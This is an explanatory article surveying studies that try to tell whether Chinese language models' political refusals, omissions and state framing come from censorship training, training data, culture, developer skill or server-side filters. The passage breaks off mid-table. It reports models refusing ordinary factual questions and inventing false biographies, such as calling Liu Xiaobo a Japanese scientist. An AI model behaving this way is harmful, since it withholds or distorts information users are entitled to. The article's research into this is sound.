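# How researchers separate censorship training from data and culture in Chinese language models

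## The possible causes of a Chinese model's political answers

Chinese companies make several of the most widely used large language models, including DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. On many political subjects, these models refuse to answer more often than American or European ones, leave more out, and at times present the Chinese government's position as plain fact. Censorship is an obvious possible cause, because Chinese rules require companies to restrict what their AI services generate. Chinese models also learn from different text, serve different customers and come from developers with different resources, all of which could also affect their answers. Researchers have tried to separate these causes in a range of studies, whose designs differ considerably in what they can establish.

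A user might ask a model what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. A factual answer would report that the Chinese army put down weeks of student-led protest in Beijing by force and killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. A model can fail to give a factual answer in several ways. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) gives examples from 145 questions on Chinese politics. ChatGLM would refuse, apologizing that as an AI assistant it could "only provide objective information". When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. A Chinese model also gave a false answer about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the government imprisoned, describing him as "a Japanese scientist"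 with a record in nuclear weapons technology.

The internet answer is an example of state framing, in which the model does not refuse but gives the government's account as fact. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a test of four Chinese models by the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, reports a blunter case. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first remarked that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China".

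A user can't tell what caused any of these outputs from the words alone. A model might call Liu a Japanese scientist because the text it learned from hardly mentioned him, because the model is weak and invents biographies for obscure people, or because later training steered it away from the truth and it made something up instead.

### From the corpus to the public service

Developers first assemble a corpus, a huge collection of web pages, books, code and other text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in that corpus. Its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, store what it has learned. The checkpoint a developer releases from this stage is the base model. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that a model at this stage holds a probability distribution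 over possible continuations, not a table of finished answers. The same question can therefore produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, so researchers compare rates over many runs or many questions.

The first alternative to censorship training as a cause is a corpus effect. If most of the Chinese text about June 1989 in a model's training data repeats the official account, the model will tend to repeat it too, even if nobody trained it to avoid the subject.

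Prompt language is closely related to training data, since a question in Chinese draws more heavily on what the model learned from Chinese text. CEIAS asked the four models it tested the same questions about some three dozen countries, in English and in Mandarin, and counted the answers in which material about China had displaced material about the country in question. On the ten most sensitive topics, the share of such answers rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. Chinese training text could explain that rise, but developers may also do more of their political training in Chinese, which would produce the same pattern. The models also differed widely. Zhipu's GLM-5 went from 8% to 62%, while Qwen 3.5 stayed near 14% in both languages. Qwen has presumably also learned from a great deal of Chinese text, so prompt language alone does not determine how often China displaces the country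 in question.

Culture and the market affect both the training text and the assistant built from it. Pan and Xu point out that users of platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin have their own habits of humour, sarcasm and indirectness, and that Chinese users may want different things from an assistant, for instance because they value privacy less. A developer who tunes a model to please those users will change its answers for commercial reasons. Developers with less money, computing power or expertise could also produce models that give shorter and less accurate answers on every subject, including politics. This explanation was more plausible for the Chinese models of 2023 than it has been since January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 matched the best American models.

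A base model continues text and makes a poor assistant. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns it into a chat model. Developers show it examples of good answers to instructions and reward it for answers that human raters or other models prefer. Post-training adds two more possible causes. General safety tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests of any kind, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. This may lead it to refuse a question about a massacre because the question involves violence, even if it has had no political training. Censorship training teaches it to refuse, deflect or give the state's line on politically restricted subjects.

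Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and the base model was never neutral, because its corpus already reflected the omissions and slant of the people who wrote it. Lin lists among the misconceptions the idea that post-training only blocks the answers of a neutral model. Comparing a model before and after censorship training therefore means comparing two sets of dispositions, both shaped by training.

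The last cause lies outside the model. A company that offers a chat model to the public can add a serving filter, software that blocks a prompt or an answer. Lin describes such filters in DeepSeek's official app, where they interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 protests. Companies that host a model for others can also add hidden instructions. CEIAS accessed its four models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, and cautions that its results may not show how the underlying models behave.

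### What Chinese rules require at each stage

The main legal text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023. Article 4 obliges providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It prohibits content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with violence, obscenity and false information. Article 7 explicitly covers both pretraining and later training, and requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources and take steps to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. Under Article 17, services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Article 14 requires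 a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it and correct the fault by measures such as further training of the model.

The filing system is still running under these Measures. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2026), the internet regulator, reported in its announcement on filings for September and October that 1,245 services had completed the process by October 31. Another 955 applications, which use a model already on file, had registered with local offices.

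A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets the thresholds that the Measures leave out. The State Administration for Market Regulation published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and it has been in force since November 1, 2025. "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction ties it to filing and registration, so a company that wants to launch a service has good reason to meet it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it.

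| Stage | Requirement or test in the standard |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | Sample every source before and after collection; reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Preparing data | Filter all of it; at least 96% must pass a manual check of 4,000 or more items, and at least 98% a technical check of a tenth or more of the data |
| Training the model | Treat the safety of its output as a main measure of quality; fine-tuning on safety examples is one suggested means |
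| Testing the model | At least 90% of sampled answers acceptable; at least 95% refusals on questions it should refuse; at most 5% on questions it should answer |
| Running the service | Screen what users type, with keywords, classifiers and other means |

For the tests, a provider lists at least 10,000 keywords and updates the list weekly. It also prepares at least 2,000 questions for checking the content of answers, 500 that the model should refuse, and 500 that it should answer, and updates them monthly. The lists are not public. CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves, which could let their models pass while still refusing many other harmless questions.

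The 90% threshold in the State Administration for Market Regulation's text applies to the model's own output, before any other processing. A company cannot meet it by placing a filter around an unrestricted model, so it has a reason to change the weights.

The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by refusing everything about Chinese politics. The model has to answer nearly all of these questions without producing content that harms the national image or undermines unity. Answers that use the state's framing meet both requirements, and a study that counts only refusals will miss them.

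The standard also groups political risks with many others. Its 31 categories include subversion, separatism, pornography, gender discrimination, defamation and the disclosure of trade secrets, and it recommends that safety examples cover all of them. Developers who follow it may therefore combine general safety tuning and censorship training in one run, on one dataset, though researchers can still distinguish the two by their effects.

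It is uncertain how closely companies follow these guidelines. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, doubts that firms in a hurry to release new models will heed every one. Most of the evidence of enforcement comes from the Chinese authorities. According to the regulator's account of a 2025 campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the company Baichuan gave up questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages, while the company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic material. In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) similarly claimed that the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of both training and output content. The stated targets of that later campaign were fabricated news, impersonation, violent or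 vulgar content and harm to minors, and the article does not describe a change to any particular model.

### Why "data or censorship" is not a clean division

The rules above apply to training data, so censorship can affect what a model learns from Chinese text. This makes it hard to treat the two as alternative explanations for the model's answers, as people often do. Under the standard, a "source" can be a whole web domain. If 6 of every 100 sampled pages on a news site fall into the prohibited categories, the provider must exclude the entire site, including the pages that don't. A model built this way may know little about a dissident because of a compliance decision its developer made before pretraining.

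The screening can miss some text. A manual check that requires 96% of the text to be clean allows 4% that is not, which would be 40 billion tokens in a trillion-token dataset. A fully compliant developer could therefore still have trained a base model on a fair amount of text about June 1989.

The state had also censored the text long before any developer collected it. In an article that Cowhig (2026) translated, the senior propaganda official Zhuang Rongwen reports that the authorities removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable information" from the Chinese internet between 2021 and 2025. The figure covers much more than politics, and it doesn't show how many items a crawler had copied before they were removed. Still, deletion on this scale leaves systematic gaps. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left material on protests and other collective action largely absent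 from the Chinese text available for training.

The authorities also add text. State media publish a great deal, and researchers have found their articles in corpora that developers use around the world. There are now official corpora made for training. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported the September release of version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, 120 gigabytes of text from an industry association that works with the national internet emergency centre. People's Daily Online (2026) covered a June meeting of an alliance devoted to a "mainstream values" corpus. The Basic Corpus is small compared with a leading model's training data, so its direct influence is probably modest. A commentary by Cowhig (2026) treats its release as a way both to keep training data ideologically pure and to make models better at Chinese, so the same decision about data can serve both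 censorship and quality.

A corpus effect does not rule out state responsibility, because the state can influence the text before a model is trained on it. That influence may also affect foreign models trained on the same pages. Studies may be able to identify the stage at which a behaviour entered the model, but whether the behaviour originated with the state is a separate question at every stage.

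### The question the studies can ask

The most useful question about a given model is how it would answer if only its political post-training were different. The corpus, the developer, the general safety tuning, the language of the prompt and any filter would all have to stay the same.

The model that the developer would have made without political restrictions usually does not exist, or exists only inside the company, so researchers need a substitute for comparison. A Western model differs from the original in almost everything. The base version of the same model is much closer in corpus and developer, but it lacks all post-training, including the parts unrelated to politics. Researchers can also train the refusals out of the chat model. The result shares nearly all of the original's training history, but it may still differ from the model the developer would have made without the restrictions.

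Even a perfect stand-in would show only which stage of training produced an answer, not what the developer intended. A company might deliberately train its model to satisfy the regulator. It might go further than the rules demand because they are vague and the penalties include suspension of the service. It might also train its model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, and so pick up refusals that no one on its staff chose. Pan and Xu define censorship as restriction that the government mandates and companies carry out under compulsion. This definition is sensible for political science, but it includes a motive, which outputs alone cannot prove. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish a causal link between regulation and the models' behaviour.

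### Comparing two gaps

Many of the designs rely on a calculation called difference-in-differences. Suppose researchers ask a Chinese model and a Western model two sets of questions, one on subjects the Chinese state restricts and one on ordinary public affairs. The refusal rates in this table are invented.

| Invented refusal rates | Restricted subjects | Ordinary subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | 50% | 12% |
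| Western model | 8% | 4% |

On restricted subjects the gap between the models is 42 percentage points. Not all of it can be political, because the Chinese model also refuses ordinary questions 8 points more often. Perhaps its developer made it cautious in general, or it copes badly with complicated questions. If this general tendency adds the same 8 points on restricted subjects, subtraction removes it:

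(50 − 8) − (12 − 4) = 34 points.

The subtraction also cancels anything that makes restricted subjects harder for both models to the same degree, such as their connection with violence.

The result depends on the assumption that, without political training, the gap between the models would have been the same on both kinds of subject. That assumption fails if the Chinese model's caution multiplies refusal rates instead of adding a fixed amount to them. If caution tripled the comparison model's rates of 4% on ordinary subjects and 8% on restricted ones, the Chinese model's rates would be 12%, as in the table, and 24% without any political training. The formula would still give (24 − 8) − (12 − 4), or 8 points of apparent censorship.

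Comparing a model's answers on restricted and other subjects can also fail to isolate censorship training, because other causes can affect the same subjects. Censors delete text about restricted subjects and leave most other text alone, so the gaps in the corpus are on the same subjects where censorship training would act. A filter that looks for political keywords also targets those subjects. The comparison doesn't cancel out either effect.

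Pan and Xu used this reasoning when they compared their full set of questions with 30 less sensitive ones. The gap in refusals between Chinese and other models was much narrower on the 30, and they conclude that training data, market aims and technical limits cannot fully explain the difference. The argument is strong against lack of skill or all-round caution as the cause, but weaker against training data because of how they chose the questions. They confirmed that a topic was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about it. Chinese text on these topics therefore survives, so a model that merely lacked the deleted material should do better on them too. Pan and Xu's conclusion still has some support, because they compared refusals, and missing text would more naturally lead to wrong answers.

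### Which comparison would expose which cause

Testing each of the seven causes requires a comparison that changes that cause and keeps as much else as possible fixed, and no single comparison does this for all seven.

| Cause | Where it enters | Comparison that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pretraining | One model before and after further pretraining on Chinese state or censored text |
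| Prompt language | The user's question | One model, with the same question in Chinese and in English |
| Culture and market | Choice of data; post-training | Chinese and Western models on subjects where tastes differ but the state imposes no limits |
| Developer skill | Every stage | Chinese and Western models on equally obscure facts with no political content |
| General safety tuning | Post-training | One model on prompts that are alike except for the country they name |
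| Censorship training | Post-training | Base and chat versions of one model, on restricted and ordinary subjects; a chat model before and after fine-tuning that removes the restrictions |
| Serving filter | The public service | The official app and the same weights on the researchers' own computers |

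## Filters added around the model

Researchers who want to study training must first account for the filter on the company's server, because it can hide what the model does. The server may block a question before it reaches the model, or delete the model's answer and show the user a refusal. Testing a model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests, therefore measures the model and the filter together and can't by itself show anything about training.

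*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that a filter on a company's servers restricts only that company's service, while restrictions in the weights come with every copy of the model. Western services also have filters, which can distort comparisons with Chinese models. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Google's Gemini refused more often overall when the researchers used its web interface, which they attributed to its safety filters.

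### What the server sends and what the user sees

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026), presented at the NDSS security conference, is the most detailed study of Chinese serving filters. In March 2025, the researchers tested the public chat websites of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance (Doubao), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen). They worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 questions that might trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. A program typed each version into a new chat five times per service, for about 6,000 chats.

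The method works because a chatbot's server sends an answer in small pieces while the model is still generating it, and the web page puts them together. The researchers decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser and compared it with what the page displayed. When they asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a short answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only an error message warning of "inappropriate content".

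The traffic also showed when a block happened. An input block came before the service had searched the web or generated any text. Some services blocked after the search, and all five sometimes blocked the output, cutting off or hiding an answer that the server had already begun to send. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen marked their blocks with explicit error codes. For Doubao and Baidu-Chat, the researchers had to infer blocks from other signs, such as pop-ups suggesting a change of subject. On screen, DeepSeek's input blocks could be mistaken for the model declining to answer, because they appeared without any warning.

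The table gives the number of questions that each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Most common type of block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | Input (74%) |
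| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | Input (89%) |

Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions and Doubao only 14, though Baidu and ByteDance work under the same national rules. Doubao's answers aren't necessarily franker. ByteDance may rely more on training, or its filter may cover fewer subjects.

When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at the input stage, it did so in all five runs. Output blocks were much less consistent. Of 349 output-blocked queries (a total that presumably counts a question separately for each service), only 29 were blocked at the output stage in every run. This difference makes sense because an input filter checks the same words on every run, while an output filter checks a newly generated answer. DeepSeek blocked its answers about China's leader in at least four of five runs in each language, probably because nearly all the answers contained Xi's name.

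Ablove and colleagues counted these blocks separately from refusals that the model itself generated. DeepSeek's model produced 36 refusals, including one to a question about the Great Leap Forward, while the service blocked 230 chats. The filter therefore caused 86% of the 266 non-answers that a user would have seen. Questions that drew refusals from the model did so in about three of five runs on average. A non-answer that appears only in some runs could therefore come from the model or from an output filter, while one that appears in every run is more likely to be an input block.

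An output block shows that the model itself had started to answer. The text that DeepSeek and Qwen sent before a block was on average almost as long as a complete answer. Blocked answers were not necessarily critical of the government. For example, Baidu-Chat hid most of an answer that described the Cultural Revolution largely as a step towards a modern, industrial society.

Some answers that passed the filters still contained state framing. When Qwen was asked five times in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post, one answer described the dismissal as a normal rotation of officials. The other four acknowledged the dismissal and mentioned reports of an affair. Removing the filter from the analysis would not remove this variation.

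The website studies have other confounds. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when the researchers asked them in English, but usually answered both in full in Chinese. Anyone who saw only the screen might have concluded that Qwen's training had made it more restrictive in English. The researchers also left web search on, so an answer could reflect the pages a service had found as well as what its model had learned. Baidu's own sites accounted for 45% of the links that Baidu-Chat returned. The name of a service may not identify the model either, since Baidu-Chat began hosting DeepSeek's models during the project.

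### Filters on programming interfaces

Many researchers, including Pan and Xu, query models through APIs instead of websites. This usually avoids the search function too, but the requests still pass through a company's servers. According to Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*, an automatic moderation system checks the input and output of every API request.

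Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, isolated this kind of filter by chance while asking models questions about extracts from companies' annual reports, such as what the revenue was. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions for Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but the model answered all 20 when Spörer sent identical requests through an intermediary called NanoGPT. Eight of the questions were about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi, and six were about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive. Spörer concludes that researchers should attribute refusals to a model and an access route together, and that a lack of refusals through an intermediary is little evidence of how the developer's own service will respond.

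Using a model through an intermediary doesn't always avoid the developer's filter. For *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 factual claims critical of China, using four wordings for each. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 requests to Kimi K3, even though they were sent through OpenRouter. The study counts these blocks as refusals and reports that Kimi K3 complied with 24% of the requests, compared with 88% for harmless political claims.

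The 24% compliance rate for China-critical claims is about 48 requests. If the model would also have complied with all 55 blocked requests, the total would be 103, or about 52%, and the gap between harmless and China-critical claims would shrink from 64 percentage points to about 36. The visible blocks therefore cannot explain the whole gap. The rest could come from the model's training, hidden instructions or other parts of the service, and Quelle and colleagues say that they cannot tell training from filtering.

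### When an error counts as an answer

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, used OpenRouter to ask 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in Traditional Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government, did not evade the question, and avoided a list of Chinese government phrases. Server errors that pointed to filtering counted as evasion, so a filter could lower a model's score.

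Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both languages. Some of its answers used state framing, such as calling Taiwan a provincial-level region of the People's Republic. For several other questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?", the server returned an HTTP 400 error. Ko recognizes this as server-side filtering but scores it like any other failure. DeepSeek-R1 also scored zero, and it recited the Chinese government's position in its written reasoning. The two models thus have the same score even though some of Qwen3 Max's failures may have come from the filter rather than the model.

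An HTTP 400 error doesn't prove that a filter blocked the question. Alibaba Cloud's *Error codes* lists many other causes, including missing fields and overlong prompts. Alibaba labels blocked content "data_inspection_failed", but Ko does not report that label. A faulty request is still unlikely, because Qwen3 Max answered other questions sent in the same way. Any filter could have been Alibaba's or OpenRouter's, since OpenRouter may apply its own. Alibaba has not published the weights of Qwen3 Max, so outsiders cannot run the model themselves to test the blocked questions without added filters.

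In Ko's study, DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that its developer may have tuned it to promote Beijing's position to foreign audiences. An English-language filter could also contribute to this pattern, as the sovereignty questions on Qwen's website show. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the difference rests on four questions. Ko's approximate test gives a p-value of 0.046, but an exact version, which suits such small numbers better, gives 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

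### Comparing published weights with the service

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which makes a more direct comparison possible. Yu (2024) made an early attempt in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Yu questioned versions of Qwen (then also known as Tongyi Qianwen), Baichuan and DeepSeek on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and compared their answers with those from the companies' services in China. Yu could access a fourth model, Yi, only on Hugging Face. The test had seven statements to agree or disagree with and open-ended questions in English and Chinese.

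Qwen and Baichuan tended to give more liberal answers on Hugging Face than on their companies' Chinese platforms. Asked in Chinese about the rule of law, Baichuan answered on Hugging Face that politics could interfere with China's legal system, and on the company's website that the courts were independent. However, when Yu asked Qwen for an imaginary speech by Donald Trump about China, it refused on Hugging Face but wrote one on its Chinese platform. DeepSeek's answers stayed close to the government's position in both places.

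The comparison couldn't isolate the filter's effect because Yu did not establish that the two versions had the same weights, hidden instructions or settings. Qwen and Baichuan also sometimes reversed their answers when Yu repeated a question in a new chat, so a difference between two single answers might be due to chance. Yu suggests training data, keyword filters and political training as possible explanations. A filter that only blocks text would not explain Baichuan's two complete but conflicting answers about the courts. Different model versions or instructions seem more likely, though random variation is also possible.

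A stronger version of this design would use the same weights for both tests and ask every question many times. Researchers would run the published weights on their own computers, without web search and with their own instructions. If the local model answered a question that the service consistently refused, something in the service would be causing the refusals.

Two models that share a name may not be a fair comparison. Fortune (2025) ran a small DeepSeek model on a laptop, and it answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The full R1 was too large for the laptop, so this model was a version of Qwen or Llama distilled from R1. Its answers could differ from those on DeepSeek's website even if the website had no filter.

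If a model still refuses or uses state framing when researchers run it locally, the behaviour must come from the weights rather than the company's serving filter, at least under the prompts and settings tested. Researchers cannot tell from this test which stage of training produced the behaviour, because the published file holds only the final weights.

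## Comparing Chinese and Western models on the same questions

Running a Chinese model locally doesn't show whether it would have answered without political training, so many studies ask Western models the same questions for comparison. Western models are only a rough substitute for an unrestricted version of the Chinese model.

Pan and Xu published one of the most thorough comparisons in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. In June 2023 they compiled 145 questions from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Each question is a request for information about a person, event, law, organization or policy. They put the questions to four Chinese and five non-Chinese models in Simplified Chinese, and also in English to all but Baidu's Ernie Bot. They asked each model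 the full list in 100 separate conversations, randomizing the order each time.

The researchers measured refusals, response length in characters, and complete inaccuracy. A response counted as a refusal if it was short and contained a stock phrase that human readers had found in the models' non-answers. It counted as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. For example, the key facts about Gao Yu were that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her.

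The table gives the results for the Chinese-language questions. The inaccuracy rates come from the regression in Pan and Xu's supplement, which leaves out the Llama models because they sometimes replied in English.

| Model | Origin | Year tested | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60.23% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% | 18% |
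| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% | 9% |
| Llama2-uncensored | US | 2023 | 2.8% | not reported |
| GPT-4 | US | 2023 | about 2% | about 10% |
| Llama2 | US | 2023 | 1.3% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 2023 | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | US | 2025 | 0% | 8% |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one. If origin made no difference, the four Chinese models would have the four highest refusal rates of the nine by chance only one time in 126. But the five American models come from only two original developers, OpenAI and Meta, and counting developers instead of models raises that chance to one in 15. The thousands of responses give precise estimates of the differences between these nine models, but they are weaker evidence about Chinese and Western models in general. Seven of the nine also date from 2023, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese model from 2025.

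The groups overlap more on accuracy. BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave completely inaccurate answers about as often as the GPT models, and only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek differed significantly from GPT-3.5. But refusals can't be inaccurate, so BaiChuan's refusals make it look more accurate than it is. If its 8% rate of completely inaccurate answers is a share of all responses, including refusals, then about 21% of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate.

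All 145 questions were asked in one conversation, so an early refusal may have made later ones more likely. Filters added by the hosting service could also have caused some of the refusals.

### Asking in English as well as Chinese

To test whether training data could explain the gap, Pan and Xu compared each model's refusals in the two languages. They reasoned that if omissions and slant in Chinese text were responsible, models should refuse more often in Chinese. All the models did, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. They conclude that training data may contribute to the gap but cannot fully explain it.

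A model stores what it learns from all languages in one set of weights, so it can use a fact from an English page in a Chinese answer. The gap between its answers to Chinese and English prompts therefore doesn't measure the effect of the training corpus. If a model trained mostly on Chinese pages never learns who a certain dissident is, it will fail to identify that person in either language. The gap would be zero, even though the corpus caused both failures.

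A language gap can also appear when the corpus is not the cause. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a model that gave facts in English but withheld them when asked in Chinese, so it had evidently learned them. Its developer may have done more political training in Chinese, or the model may have inferred from the language what the user expected to hear.

Other tests have found little difference between languages, or the opposite pattern. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports on more than 100 prompts to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, covering around 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin. In Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, the China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China was a risk to national security. The English answer followed the Chinese leadership's priorities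 more closely than the Chinese or Danish ones did. This is only one question, but it shows how a third language can help researchers see whether the English or the Chinese answer is the unusual one. According to the China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), SpeechMap, a project that tests what chatbots will discuss, used Finnish in this way when it put 50 questions to Chinese models.

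The GPT models' answers in Chinese are better evidence that the corpus is not the main cause of refusals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o also learned from Chinese web pages, many of them censored, but almost never refused. Some exposure to Chinese text is therefore not enough to produce refusals, although it does affect what Western models say in Chinese. The argument would be stronger if researchers knew how much Chinese text each developer used and how the developer chose it.

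Lim and Röttger (2026) built a dataset that varies more of these factors at once. Its 36,000 prompts ask American and Chinese models, in English and Chinese, to write about 60 political issues from the two countries. The American issues let researchers check whether a Chinese model treats all politics differently or only politics that concern China.

### Comparing sensitive and less sensitive questions

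The gap between Chinese and Western models is much smaller on Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive questions, which weakens developer skill, culture and market demand as general explanations. It is weaker evidence against training data as the explanation, because Chinese text about those less sensitive subjects survives censorship.

The two sets of questions, listed in full in Pan and Xu's supplement, also differ in tone and in how well known their subjects are. The less sensitive questions cover Mao Zedong, Xi Jinping, Taiwan, George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and China's Charity Law, among other subjects. The sensitive questions cover some famous subjects, such as the Dalai Lama, but also a 2013 protest in a village in Xiamen and a 2011 protest over lead poisoning in one county of Jiangsu province. A model with modest knowledge could manage the first set and fail on much of the second without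 any political training. Several of the sensitive questions also contain an accusation, such as China's "forced demolition" of churches, while most of the less sensitive ones are neutral.

The supplement also reports answer lengths, which allow a comparison that does not depend on refusals. The table gives each model's average length in characters at the lowest temperature tested (temperature controls how random the output is). The averages for all 145 questions exclude refusals, and the percentages are calculated from the two averages.

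| Model | 30 less sensitive questions | All 145 questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 602 | 425 | −29% |
| Ernie Bot | 321 | 246 | −23% |
| BaiChuan | 422 | 337 | −20% |
| GPT-4o | 1,102 | 965 | −12% |
| GPT-4 | 413 | 382 | −8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 550 | 513 | −7% |
| ChatGLM | 457 | 447 | −2% |
| Llama2-uncensored | 331 | 328 | −1% |
| Llama2 | 322 | 318 | −1% |

Much of the average gap in answer length between the Chinese and American models comes from GPT-4o, and DeepSeek's answers to the full list were longer than GPT-4's. The change in length when the sensitive questions were included is more informative. Answers from DeepSeek, Ernie Bot and BaiChuan shortened more than those from any American model. The American models' smaller reductions may be because there is less to write about obscure events. The extra reduction in the Chinese models could come from censorship training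 or from gaps in Chinese text.

Refusals also varied by sensitive subject. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues, then protest and association. It seldom refused questions about historical tragedies or about Chinese leaders and policies, and the other Chinese models showed a similar pattern. The historical questions covered the Great Famine, the Cultural Revolution and a siege in which many civilians starved. General safety tuning to avoid violence and death should have led models to refuse such questions, so it explains the pattern poorly. The training data could still explain it, since the Chinese state publishes its own accounts of these events and has removed much of the text about protests.

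### A model from before the 2023 rules

Pan and Xu also compared models from before and after the Interim Measures of August 2023. The ChatGLM version they tested was based on a release from before the measures, and it refused 10% of the questions. The other three Chinese models came later and refused between 32% and 60%. Refusal rates for the non-Chinese models hardly changed over the same period, so a worldwide trend towards more cautious chatbots is unlikely to explain the difference.

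ChatGLM's low refusal rate also weakens some rival explanations. Its developers worked with Chinese text, served Chinese users, and had no obvious technical advantage over Baidu. If any of those conditions were enough to cause frequent refusals, ChatGLM should have refused often too.

But only one of the four Chinese models predates the rules, and the earliest of four would have the lowest refusal rate one time in four by chance. Pan and Xu point out that ChatGLM came from an academic setting, which might have made its developers less inclined to restrict it. Political control also predates the rules, since Chinese companies had long been responsible for censoring their online platforms. A more convincing test would compare several developers' models from just before and just after the rules, preferably using successive versions from each developer.

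Pan and Xu make no causal claim because their study is "observational and cross-sectional". They accept that training data, engineering choices and general tendencies of the models may each explain part of the gap. They also mention that wording is a limit, since they asked about Ai Weiwei as a "pro-democracy activist" and a model might have answered if they had called him an artist.

### Moral judgments in Mandarin

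Models can also differ in their moral judgments, even when they don't refuse or get a fact wrong. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked models to rate how acceptable various acts were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some scenarios depended on whether public institutions work properly, such as paying an official for a permit, evading tax or breaking the law in protest. Control scenarios concerned private life, such as deceiving a friend. The study mainly compares responses across nine languages, but one exploratory part compares DeepSeek V3 with Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok.

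The private scenarios and the English results serve as checks. If DeepSeek were stricter about everything in Mandarin, it should also rate the private scenarios lower. If it were stricter about institutions in every language, the difference should be just as large in English. Political training aimed at Chinese-language discussion of government would mainly affect the institutional scenarios in Mandarin.

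In the second of Powdthavee's two studies, DeepSeek rated the institutional acts in Mandarin as less acceptable than the Western models did, with a rank-biserial correlation of 0.158. This means a randomly drawn Western rating will be higher than a randomly drawn DeepSeek rating about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. The ratings did not clearly differ on the private scenarios in Mandarin, and differed only slightly on the institutional scenarios in English.

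In the first study, the control had gone the other way:

| Mean acceptability, first study | DeepSeek | Western models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, institutional | 2.36 | 2.84 | −0.48 |
| Mandarin, private | 2.12 | 1.79 | +0.33 |
| English, institutional | 2.71 | 2.94 | −0.23 |

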